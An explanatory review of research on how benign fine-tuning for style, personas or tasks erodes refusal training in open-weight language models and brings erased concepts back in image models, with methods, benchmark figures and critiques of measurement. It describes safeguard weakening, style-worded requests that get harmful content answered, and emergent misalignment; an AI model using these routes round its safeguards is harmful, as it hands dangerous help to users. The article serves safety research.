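# Why fine-tuning for style or personalization undoes safety training in open-weight models

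## How one training procedure produces both safety and style

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers fine-tune language models to refuse harmful requests, and image models to stop producing nudity or a particular person's face. Users then fine-tune the same models for their own purposes, such as making a chatbot talk like a character from a novel or having an image generator produce pictures of their dog. Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model, which makes this second round of training cheap and common.

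Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can undo some of its safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some language models that had refused nearly every harmful test request answered as many as 85.7 per cent of those requests after such fine-tuning. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in image models fine-tuned on pictures of Pokémon. One possible explanation is that the same procedure produces both safety and style, so using it again for style undoes part of the safety training. Whether that is right depends on details of the procedure.

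### Weights, losses and gradient steps

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities using layers of large matrices, whose entries make up most of the model's weights. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

Training needs a measure of error, which researchers call the loss. For text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.02, the loss is about 3.9. At a probability of 0.9 it is about 0.1. The gradient of the loss tells, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

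θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. Gradient descent repeats this step over many examples.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the rule to pairs of a prompt x and a desired answer y, with the loss L(θ) = −log p(y | x) averaged over the pairs. To train a refusal, a developer might pair a request for help breaking into a neighbour's house with a polite refusal. To train a persona, a user might pair a question about boiling an egg with a correct answer in the voice of a tired ship's captain. In both cases, the computer calculates the probability of the target text, takes the gradient of the loss and updates the weights. The loss doesn't account for the purpose of an example or for which earlier examples mattered for safety.

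Developers often train safety and style in a single run. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open language models, describes a fine-tuning mix of 2,268,468 prompts for the smaller reasoning model. About 4 per cent of them (89,642) concern safety, and the rest include mathematics, code, ordinary chat and 290 prompts about the model's own identity. While designing the mix, the developers also added each kind of data separately to a small base set of reasoning examples. Adding the safety data raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, from 19.0 to 33.0, while two coding scores fell by a few points. Perhaps the safety data contained more conversation than the base set did. Even so, data chosen for safety changed behaviour that had little to do with safety, and data chosen for other purposes could presumably change safety behaviour too.

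### Preference training

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model only good answers to copy, while preference training uses a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the older version of preference training before proposing a simpler one. In the older version, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to increase the predicted reward of its answers, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

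Their simpler method, DPO, does without the separate reward model. Write p for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and p₀ for the probability from a fixed reference copy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The loss for one pair is

−log σ( β log[p(better)/p₀(better)] − β log[p(worse)/p₀(worse)] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how closely training holds the model to the reference. The gradient of this loss raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. The step is larger when the model has the two in the wrong order.

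In safety training, the preferred answer to a harmful prompt is a refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) takes both answers in each pair from the model's own output, matching a natural refusal with an unsafe completion to the same harmful prompt. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, separates the effects of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to phrase refusals in fluent Hausa. Adding DPO taught them when to refuse, reducing mistaken refusals of harmless prompts to 11 per cent while the models still refused every harmful one. The ability to phrase a refusal is therefore partly separate from the tendency to give one, and a customized model could keep the ability while losing some of the tendency.

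The developer's training compares the model with a reference copy, but the loss in ordinary supervised fine-tuning includes no such comparison. If a user later fine-tunes the model on answers in the style of a ship's captain, nothing in the loss automatically pulls it back towards the safe model.

### LoRA

Changing every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, on the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. LoRA freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

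W = W₀ + BA

Training changes only B and A. The rank r is the width they share, and it limits how many independent directions the weight change can have. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained parameters as the rank times the sum of the matrix's input and output dimensions. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B is 4096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4096, so LoRA trains 16 × 8192 = 131,072 parameters, or 0.78 per cent of that number. The reduction is greater for larger models. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices, at a lower rank, and cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

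Freezing W₀ does not protect what safety training put there. Each adapted layer computes W₀x + BAx for its input x, whether the prompt is harmful or harmless. B starts at zero, so the customized model behaves exactly like the original before the first training step, but after that the added part can reinforce or counteract anything the frozen part does. Freezing does make the change reversible. As Hu and colleagues point out, subtracting BA restores the original matrix, though this also removes the customization.

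### Image models

A text-to-image diffusion model learns by removing noise. Training takes a captioned picture, adds random noise of varying strength, and has the model reconstruct the original from the noisy version and the caption. The loss is the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original, and gradient descent lowers it as before. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, guided by the text. Teaching it a drawing style therefore takes only captioned examples, such as a watercolour of a lighthouse with the caption "a lighthouse in watercolour". Fine-tuning can change the weights directly or through LoRA's added matrices. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for teaching the model a particular subject, such as one dog, from about three to five photographs. Each photograph gets the caption "a [V]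 dog", where [V] is a rare string that means almost nothing to the model beforehand. After fine-tuning, a user can include the string in a prompt to get pictures of that dog in a bucket or in front of the Acropolis.

Ruiz and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on pictures of one dog slowly forgot how to draw other dogs. To prevent this, they added a second term to the loss that trains the model to keep reproducing pictures of ordinary dogs it generated before fine-tuning. This works for the class the term covers, but a user who wants the model to keep drawing ordinary dogs has no reason to add a similar term to preserve its safeguards.

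Developers can add those safeguards the same way. Concept erasure changes an image model's weights so that it no longer produces a named person, object, style or kind of content. Kim and colleagues found that several erasure methods designed to retrain the full model work equally well when trained as a LoRA. The safeguard and the style are then both low-rank additions to the same matrices. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) likewise treat erasure and later customization as successive updates to one model in *Unstable Unlearning*, and ask whether the erasure survives the customization.

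### Safeguards in the weights and filters outside the model

Some protection comes from a filter, a separate program that checks requests before the model receives them or answers before the user does. *WildGuard* (2024) describes one for text, a moderation model that detects harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals. Its training set contains 86,759 harmful and harmless items. The Olmo developers drew 38,315 of their safety prompts from the wider WildGuard collection, so they trained the model itself to refuse using data closely related to the filter's.

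Fine-tuning a model leaves such a filter unchanged, because the filter has its own weights. But whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to use a filter with it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can require one, and can also screen the data that customers submit for fine-tuning, though Kim and colleagues warn that harmless data can pass such a screen and still weaken the model's safeguards. A downloaded model may have only the safeguards in its weights, which fine-tuning can change.

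### How researchers score safety

For language models, the standard test is a list of harmful requests. The researcher runs them all through the model, a judge labels each answer, and the attack success rate is the share of requests that the model answers instead of refusing. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, for a set H of harmful prompts,

ASR = (number of prompts in H whose answer the judge labels unsafe) / |H|

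The name is a little misleading here, since nobody is attacking the model in benign customization. Safety erosion is a rise in this number after fine-tuning that was not intended to raise it.

The judge is nearly always another model. SORRY-Bench, a widely used test with 440 requests in 44 categories, comes with a judge trained on 2,640 hand-labelled answers to tell refusals from compliance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that this judge reached 81 per cent agreement with human labels, after correcting for chance. Other judges, such as Meta's Llama Guard, check for harmful content instead of compliance, and the two kinds can disagree. A model that responds to a request for an insult with a mild one has complied without doing much harm, and Fraser and colleagues found examples of this among the answers counted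 as failures.

Safety judges can also misclassify the replies of models that fine-tuning has broken. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested models fine-tuned on various tasks with 1,840 harmful prompts from several benchmarks. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered every prompt with a single letter or word. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives no help with a harmful request. A high unsafe score can mean that a model has stopped refusing or that it can no longer write a proper answer, and the only way to tell which is to check the answers.

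Results also vary by chance. When Fraser and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning run with the same data and settings, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the random seed. Differences of a few points between two papers, or between two defences tested in one run each, therefore mean little. The rise itself is more reliable, because in these experiments the share ended up well above its starting point for every combination of model and human-written dataset.

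Researchers test image models with prompts that should produce the forbidden content, then check the pictures with a classifier chosen for that content. Suriyakumar and colleagues used a celebrity detector for erased faces, a classifier named Q16 for violence and self-harm, and CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, for erased objects. For the character Iron Man, they asked a multimodal language model who was in the picture.

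To detect nudity, most researchers use NudeNet, which gives a confidence score for each exposed body part, and choose a cut-off for what counts. *TEA* sets the cut-off at 0.6 for most of its tests and 0.45 for one. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) sets it at 0.8 because NudeNet raises many false alarms at lower values. *VisualErase* (2026) also requires a second model to confirm that recognizable anatomy is present, on the grounds that counting every detection overstates how much explicit content has come back. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) uses a cut-off of 0.45 and adds an AI judge that rates each picture from 1 to 5. These methods differ, so nudity rates are hard to compare across papers. Comparing rates before and after fine-tuning with the same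 detector is safer, at least if fine-tuning has not made the pictures more prone to false alarms.

Damage inflates an image model's safety score, because unusable images contain no nudity, whereas it lowers a language model's score. Suriyakumar and colleagues left one erasure method out of their unsafe-content results because it had stopped the model from generating any usable images. *TEA* (2026) notes that some methods for erasing celebrities succeed partly because they produce no face at all. Careful studies therefore report image quality, or success on concepts that should remain, alongside the safety score.

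### The argument

The claim that customization erodes safety because both come from the same procedure rests on three premises.

Safety training and customization change the same weights, and nothing protects the safety training from later changes. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* that any change to the weights can therefore compromise safety. This is hard to dispute for ordinary fine-tuning, but whether it has to stay true is an open question. If safety occupied a small, separate region of the weights, a developer could lock that region and let users change the rest.

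The second premise is that safety tuning suppresses abilities without removing them. Guo and colleagues describe refusal as routing, in which the model still represents harmful content internally and safety tuning directs those representations towards a refusal. This premise explains why fine-tuning on harmless data can bring back competent harmful answers. If safety tuning had destroyed the knowledge behind those answers, a model that lost its refusals would still answer poorly, because harmless data would not supply that knowledge.

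The third premise is that training on harmless data can push the weights in directions that matter for safety. This is the least obvious of the three, because a randomly chosen direction in a space with billions of dimensions has almost no overlap with any small set of directions fixed in advance. An update for mathematics or watercolours should therefore miss the safety-relevant directions nearly every time. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) accept that the first steps may well miss them, but argue that the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast its slope changes as the weights move, can then bend the path towards them.

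If all three premises hold, customization can erode safety without anyone intending it. The premises don't establish how often this happens or how much safety is lost, and neither depends on the training procedure alone. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own answers to a set of ordinary questions, and then on human-written answers to the same questions. They used the same procedure both times, but training on the model's own answers damaged safety far less.

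## Refusals lost when language models are given a style, a persona or a task

Safety erosion is the change in a model's attack success rate on a fixed set of harmful requests. If the rate is ASR₀ before fine-tuning on harmless data and ASR₁ afterwards,

erosion = ASR₁ − ASR₀

The training data must contain no harmful requests or answers, since the model could learn from them. The judge and the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) must also stay the same, because changing either can change the measured refusal rate even if the weights don't change.

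### The first measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, made this comparison with two chatbots current at the time, Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's own service. The training data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Fraser and colleagues, who later reused these versions of the datasets, note that they omit any safety-related questions. The training data therefore contained no harmful answers, but no refusals either.

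The test used 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies forbid. GPT-4 rated every answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the main figure is the share of answers that scored 5. After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, that share rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2, or from one answer to 53. Fine-tuning on Dolly produced smaller increases, from 4.5 to 23.9 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6 to 12.1 per cent for Llama-2. The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about pictures, so that it could accept images. Its share of answers scoring 5 rose from 0 to 18.8 per cent.

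In every one of these runs, the models' willingness to help increased more for requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other kinds of request. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these areas less thoroughly, but say the cause could instead lie in the text the models were first trained on.

### Forgetting, deliberate attacks and emergent misalignment

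Safety erosion might be one symptom of a wider loss. Neural networks often lose earlier skills when they train on a new task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and Qi and colleagues mention it as a possible cause of their results. But a model that has forgotten a great deal should be worse at everything, including harmful tasks. They saw a hint of this when more passes through Alpaca did not always produce more harmful answers, probably because the overtrained model had become worse at answering in general. Safety erosion is the narrower case in which the model still answers competently but no longer refuses harmful requests.

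Asif and Amiri (2026) argue in *RefusalGuard* that generic forgetting cannot fully explain the loss of refusals. They found that the internal activity that accompanies refusal shifted in step with the rise in harmful answers. However, the model they studied had been fine-tuned on harmful examples, so their conclusion applies to benign customization only if harmless data has the same internal effect.

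Deliberate harmful fine-tuning does much more damage than benign customization. When Qi and colleagues trained the same two models on openly harmful examples, the share of answers given the highest harmfulness score reached about 80 per cent for Llama-2 and 92 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. People who train a model this way know what the result will be, whereas those who customize one for a benign purpose have no reason to look for the smaller effect. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a chatbot for high-school students and trusts the original model's safety training to carry over.

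Emergent misalignment differs from safety erosion in that training on narrowly bad data produces broadly bad behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and the models then gave misaligned answers to a wide range of questions unrelated to code. One account is that insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so training on it moves the model towards such characters. A model with emergent misalignment might suggest something dangerous when a user asks how to boil an egg. A model with safety erosion will explain how to boil the egg but misbehave when somebody asks it to, and its training data contained nothing bad.

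### Style

The wording of a request can affect whether a model refuses it, even without fine-tuning. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, took 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and separated the harmful core of each from its style, the words that ask for a particular form of answer. In "create a list of chemical warfare agents", the style is "create a list of" and the core is "chemical warfare agents". They tested the full requests and the cores alone on 36 models, and 32 answered more of the full requests. One Mistral model refused "chemical warfare agents" alone but complied when asked for a list.

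Some of that gap may come from the comparison itself. A bare noun phrase contains no request, so a model can reply with a definition or a question, which a judge will probably consider safe. But Xiao and colleagues found the same effect in a separate controlled test in which they added the styles themselves. They also examined the public instruction data used to train the OLMo models. The style wordings that got harmful requests answered appeared more often in that data than the ones that did not. They hypothesize that a model trained on many harmless requests for lists learns to associate lists with harmless intent.

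To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on several versions of 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, changing only the style. In one version, the instructions were worded to request every answer as a list, and in another, as a poem. A third version kept the original mixture of styles, and a fourth removed the style wording. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the answers, and the researchers discarded any that touched on safety. They then put the harmful requests into the same styles.

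Fine-tuning raised the attack success rate in every combination of training style and test style. The increase was largest when the harmful request matched the style of the training data. Training on lists caused the largest increase overall, including some increase for requests in other styles, and training on the original mixture caused the smallest. Replacing styled examples with plain ones removed most of the extra increase for matching styles. All the versions covered the same subjects, so the differences between them must come from style.

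In a larger experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 examples per style and tested each model in the style it was trained on. The table shows the change in attack success rate, in percentage points, with no defence.

| Style of training and test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 | +28.0 | +7.5 |
| Poem | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
| News story | +39.7 | +34.2 | +1.6 |
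| Legal document | +70.5 | +56.7 | +43.7 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | +13.2 | +16.0 |
| Code | +11.4 | +36.0 | +2.9 |

Shakespearean English made the Qwen model slightly safer, but the original model must have answered more than half of the harmful requests, because a defence named SafeStyle lowered the rate in that style by 50.5 points. The figures for legal documents are the most alarming, though some of that rise may be compliance that does little harm. A mock contract for an illegal scheme, for example, may be of little use to a criminal. Gemma's small rises for lists, news and code show that the outcome depends on the model as well as the style.

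### Personas

A persona goes further than a format because it gives the model a character, and some characters would help with a crime. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, made 95 copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained each to play one role from RoleBench, a public dataset of answers in character. They tested the copies on the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was a refusal. The original model refused 98.46 per cent of the instructions, while the copies refused 74.78 per cent on average. The role-play score, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 19.62 to 27.32 over the same training, so the loss of refusals was not part of a general breakdown.

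Models lost more refusals when given more villainous characters, but they also lost some when given heroes. Po, named in the paper's title, is the good-natured panda from *Kung Fu Panda*. In the paper's opening example, a model uses his playful tone to justify something harmful.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten of the roles on three models. The average refusal rate over three sets of harmful requests fell from 95.1 to 73.0 per cent for Llama-3-8B, from 94.3 to 81.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 98.1 to 91.4 for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma's rate fell less than a third as much as Llama's. Llama's refusal rate also fell from 78.8 to 46.1 per cent on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to avoid a refusal. The other two models started with much lower refusal rates on jailbreaks, and these rose slightly.

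Playing a character may itself cause part of the loss. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) examined models that were given a persona in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Early in a conversation, they answered more harmful requests than the same models without a persona, but also refused more harmless ones. As the conversation continued, they refused harmful requests more often and behaved more like the ordinary model. Zhao and colleagues measured how a role prompt affects role-play scores but not refusals, so their results don't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the training. Unlike a persona in a prompt, which a user can delete, a trained persona stays in the weights.

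Even a pleasant trait can weaken refusals. According to *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), general training for warmth makes a model comply with harmful requests in a friendly tone, while training with a less agreeable persona leads it to refuse warmly. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which warm training answers raised sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, by 11 percentage points. Perhaps warm examples teach a model agreement along with kindness, and the agreement weakens its refusals.

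### Guard models

Safety filters, also called guard models, are often language models themselves, and a company may want to adapt one to medical or legal text. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca. The refusal rate of one of them, IBM's Granite Guardian, fell from 85 per cent to 0.

That is the most dramatic figure in this literature, but there is little evidence behind it. The researchers used a keyword search to detect refusals in the model's responses to 20 harmful prompts, and found them in 17 responses before fine-tuning and none afterwards. The model didn't comply with any of the requests before or after fine-tuning. The researchers classed all 20 of the later responses as "ambiguous", which they describe as off-topic and incoherent.

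Refusal is also an odd measure for a guard model, whose job is to label requests as harmful or harmless. Before any fine-tuning, Meta's LlamaGuard "refused" only 1 of the 20 harmful prompts, and 18 of its outputs counted as ambiguous. After fine-tuning it refused 3. LlamaGuard became slightly safer by this measure, but the result is weak evidence that its safety changed in either direction.

Hossain and colleagues also measured the distance between the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts. In Granite Guardian, this distance fell from 12.19 to 0.00, and several other measures of internal structure also fell to zero. This suggests that the model had stopped distinguishing between inputs of any kind. A filter in that state is useless and could let anything through, but the result looks more like a general breakdown than a specific loss of safety.

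The results for WildGuard are easier to interpret, because the researchers tested it a second time on four benchmarks with LlamaGuard as the judge. Its attack success rate rose from 9.2 to 17.1 per cent. The paper presents guard models as more fragile than general-purpose ones, partly because of a 55-point loss of refusals that it attributes to Qi and colleagues. The largest rise Qi and colleagues reported after harmless fine-tuning was 26.3 points, on a different measure.

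### Refusal phrases and tone

Keyword searches for refusals take little compute, and many studies still use them. The program looks for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" and counts any answer without one as a successful attack. Style training could easily make these counts wrong. A model trained to talk like a ship's captain might refuse to help with a forged passport by saying "Not aboard my vessel, lad," which no standard list of phrases would include. The program would also count an answer as a refusal if it began "I'm sorry you're having such a hard week" and went on to give full instructions.

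In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted refusal phrases and also had a judge model score harm from 1 to 5. The two measures sometimes disagreed widely. One model, from an experiment meant to weaken refusals, used no refusal phrase in 96 per cent of its answers to AdvBench. That count alone would have suggested that the model had almost entirely stopped refusing, but its average harm score was only 1.90, which means at most 22.5 per cent of the answers can have scored 5.

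Phrase counts also don't distinguish a careful model from a useless one. Wang and colleagues trained another model to give a single fixed refusal. It got a perfect safety score on AdvBench, but it also refused all 200 harmless instructions they tried.

Counting phrases can therefore make a change of tone look like a loss of safety, but this cannot explain most of the evidence for erosion. Qi and colleagues counted only answers to which GPT-4 gave the worst harm score, and an answer in a captain's voice would not get that score unless it also gave harmful help. Xiao and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the answers and found that their comparison of the 36 models held up with other judges. The role-play figures are more open to this problem because GPT-4o was used to detect refusals, so a rambling answer in character that neither refused nor helped could count against the model. The fall from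 98.46 to 74.78 per cent may therefore overstate the increase in answers that give harmful help.

### How large the effect is

Papers from 2026 disagree about how much damage ordinary harmless data does. Wang and colleagues call it comparatively modest. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, or the chat summaries in SAMSum. The resulting models failed to refuse 4, 3 and 2 per cent of AdvBench prompts respectively. The harm scores were between 1.04 and 1.06, so the models were not adding apologetic phrases to harmful answers.

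Asif and Amiri report about ten times as much damage. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K raised its attack success rate from about 7 per cent to between 34 and 39 per cent on three benchmarks. Fine-tuning on medical exam questions or general instructions gave similar results, and the smaller Gemma-2-2B reached 46 per cent on one benchmark after training on GSM8K. Guo and colleagues report the highest figure, 85.7 per cent, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that earlier work found severe damage after only 100 harmless examples.

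| Study | Model | Harmless data | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | GPT-4 gives the top harm score | 5.5% to 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | GPT-4 gives the top harm score | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 95 roles | GPT-4o finds no refusal | 1.5% to 25.2% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | GPT-4o judges the attack successful | up 41.6 points |
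| Xiao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | GPT-4o judges the attack successful | up 4.8 points |
| Asif and Amiri | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | no refusal, on AdvBench | 36% afterwards |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | no refusal phrase, on AdvBench | 3% afterwards |

The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile. Both papers trained on GSM8K and tested on AdvBench, and their measures are similar. Asif and Amiri's attack success and refusal rates always add up to 1, so they too count every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure. Chance is unlikely to explain the 33-point gap, which is far wider than the spread between Fraser and colleagues' repeated runs. The models differ in size, but when Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 8B model, using Alpaca, its average harm score on AdvBench was only 1.13.

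There is reason to be cautious about the higher figure. After the GSM8K training, 42 per cent of Llama's answers to AdvBench received a harm rating at or near the maximum, but only 36 per cent counted as non-refusals. At least 6 per cent of the answers must therefore have counted as both refusals and seriously harmful. For the model that Asif and Amiri protected with their defence, the overlap was at least 20 per cent. Either the refusal detector or the harm judge made many mistakes. Both papers also use ordinary fine-tuning as a baseline. Wang and colleagues' specially constructed data looks more powerful if ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety only a little, whereas Asif and Amiri's defence looks better if it weakens safety a lot. That doesn't make either number wrong, but neither team had much reason to investigate why it got its baseline result.

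Comparisons within a single paper are more informative because the test and the judge stay the same. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on Dolly and on Alpaca. Its attack success rate rose by 41.6 points after Dolly and 4.8 after Alpaca, a gap about as wide as the one between the two GSM8K results. More training does not explain the larger rise after Dolly, since the model went through about 15,000 Dolly examples twice and 52,000 Alpaca examples once. Gemma-3-12B's attack success rate rose by 33.8 points after Dolly and fell by 0.3 after Alpaca.

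Measured harm also depends on which harmful requests are used. AdvBench consists mostly of blunt instructions, which current models refuse easily. After the same Alpaca training, Wang and colleagues' 3B model had an average harm score of 1.04 on AdvBench but 1.50 on SORRY-Bench and 1.68 on HarmBench, another standard set. Some of that difference was probably there before fine-tuning. Still, a study that used only AdvBench could miss a loss of refusals on less obvious requests.

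The measured effects range from almost nothing to tens of percentage points, depending on the model and the data. Training settings probably account for some of the remaining disagreement. A dataset's name is a poor guide to the risk. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, Alpaca did more damage than Dolly to both models. Xiao and colleagues found the reverse with newer models and a version of Alpaca whose answers came from GPT-4o. Anyone who customizes a model has to test the finished version to find out how many of its refusals remain.

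## Erased concepts that return in customized image models

An image model cannot refuse a request as a chatbot does. If its developer has erased an actor from it, a prompt for the actor's portrait still produces a picture, but the face should be someone else's. Fine-tuning the model on other images can bring the actor's face back, a form of safety erosion called concept resurgence. Researchers measure it much as they measure lost refusals, by running the same test before and after fine-tuning.

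### How concept erasure works

At each step of making a picture, a diffusion model predicts which part of the current image is noise. It usually does this twice, once with the user's prompt c and once with a blank prompt ∅. The difference between the two predictions is the effect of the prompt, and the software exaggerates that effect by a factor w so that the picture follows the prompt more closely:

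ε_guided(x, c) = ε(x, ∅) + w[ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

Here x is the noisy image and ε is the predicted noise.

ESD, one of the earlier erasure methods, applies the same idea in reverse. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, whose predictions are ε₀, and uses them to compute a target for prompts that name the concept. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the target as

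target = ε₀(x, ∅) − η[ε₀(x, c) − ε₀(x, ∅)]

where η sets how far to push the model away from the concept. Training then reduces the squared difference ‖ε(x, c) − target‖².

Suppose one entry of the noise prediction is 0.5 for the prompt "nudity" and 0.2 for a blank prompt. With η = 1, ESD trains the model towards 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1, which is beyond the blank prediction in the direction away from "nudity". SDD, a related method, trains it towards the blank prediction, 0.2. After SDD, the model should respond to the concept's name as if the user had typed nothing. Apart from the target, the loss is the same one that users minimize when they teach the model a drawing style.

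UCE (unified concept editing) changes the model's cross-attention layers, through which words influence the picture. In these layers, two matrices turn each word's vector into a key and a value. The keys determine which words matter for which part of the picture, and the values determine what those words contribute. UCE computes new matrices that give an erased name about the same keys and values as a more general phrase, such as "a celebrity", while keeping those for a list of other words close to what they were. This problem has an exact solution, so UCE can calculate the matrices directly, without gradient steps.

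MACE (mass concept erasure) combines a direct edit with fine-tuning. The text encoder processes a prompt as a whole, so an actor's name also affects the vectors for "a portrait of". MACE edits the cross-attention matrices so those surrounding words behave as if the prompt contained a general term in place of the name. It then trains a LoRA that reduces the picture's dependence on the name itself. SalUn and Scissorhands identify the weights that influence the concept most and fine-tune those. EraseDiff also fine-tunes the model, using one optimization problem nested inside another.

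### Celebrities, cars and Iron Man

Suriyakumar and colleagues applied these seven methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight model from 2022, and then fine-tuned the results on harmless pictures. They erased 100 celebrities and trained on portraits of ten others. They erased cars, ships and birds and trained on subjects such as trout, bees and roses. They erased Iron Man and trained on other fictional characters. For hate, harassment, violence and self-harm, they used prompts that had never produced an inappropriate picture in ten attempts. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that contained the erased content before and after fine-tuning.

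| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 to 95.0 | 0 to 10.0 | 19.2 to 99.0 | 54.7 to 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 to 96.5 | 0 to 10.0 | 0 to 35.5 | no usable images |
| EraseDiff | 0 to 69.3 | 0 to 36.7 | 0.2 to 99.5 | 31.7 to 87.6 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 to 89.3 | 0 to 13.3 | 39.9 to 99.9 | 40.3 to 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 to 93.9 | 0 to 10.0 | 83.1 to 91.3 | 84.0 to 87.2 |
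| MACE | 4.2 to 39.1 | 10.0 to 26.7 | 4.5 to 3.3 | 27.5 to 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0 to 0 | 2.3 to 3.0 | 64.9 to 67.0 |

After the new training, ESD's erasure of celebrities had almost disappeared. Portraits of different film stars have much in common, so the training may have restored a general ability to draw famous faces. That explanation works less well for objects, because training on fish and flowers brought back cars, ships and birds in 99.5 per cent of the pictures, even though EraseDiff had removed them almost perfectly.

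Small increases in the table don't always mean that the erasure survived. All the unsafe-content prompts had originally produced inappropriate pictures at least 70 per cent of the time, so UCE, at 64.9 per cent, had removed little, and there is no sign that SalUn, at 84.0 per cent, had removed anything. SalUn's starting figure for objects also has an error margin of 53 points. MACE's objects did stay erased. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe a modest resurgence for MACE on all four tasks, but their figure for objects fell slightly.

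The Iron Man results are the weakest evidence because the test seems to have been small. Every rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, so 10 per cent may mean three pictures.

The team repeated part of the experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with three of the methods. ESD rose from 29.1 to 92.9 per cent on celebrities and from 15.5 to 78.0 per cent on unsafe content, but Iron Man did not return. UCE again barely changed on celebrities. On the older model, ESD's resurgence became much worse as the number of erased celebrities or objects grew, but the other six methods did not show this pattern.

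### Erased objects under other prompts

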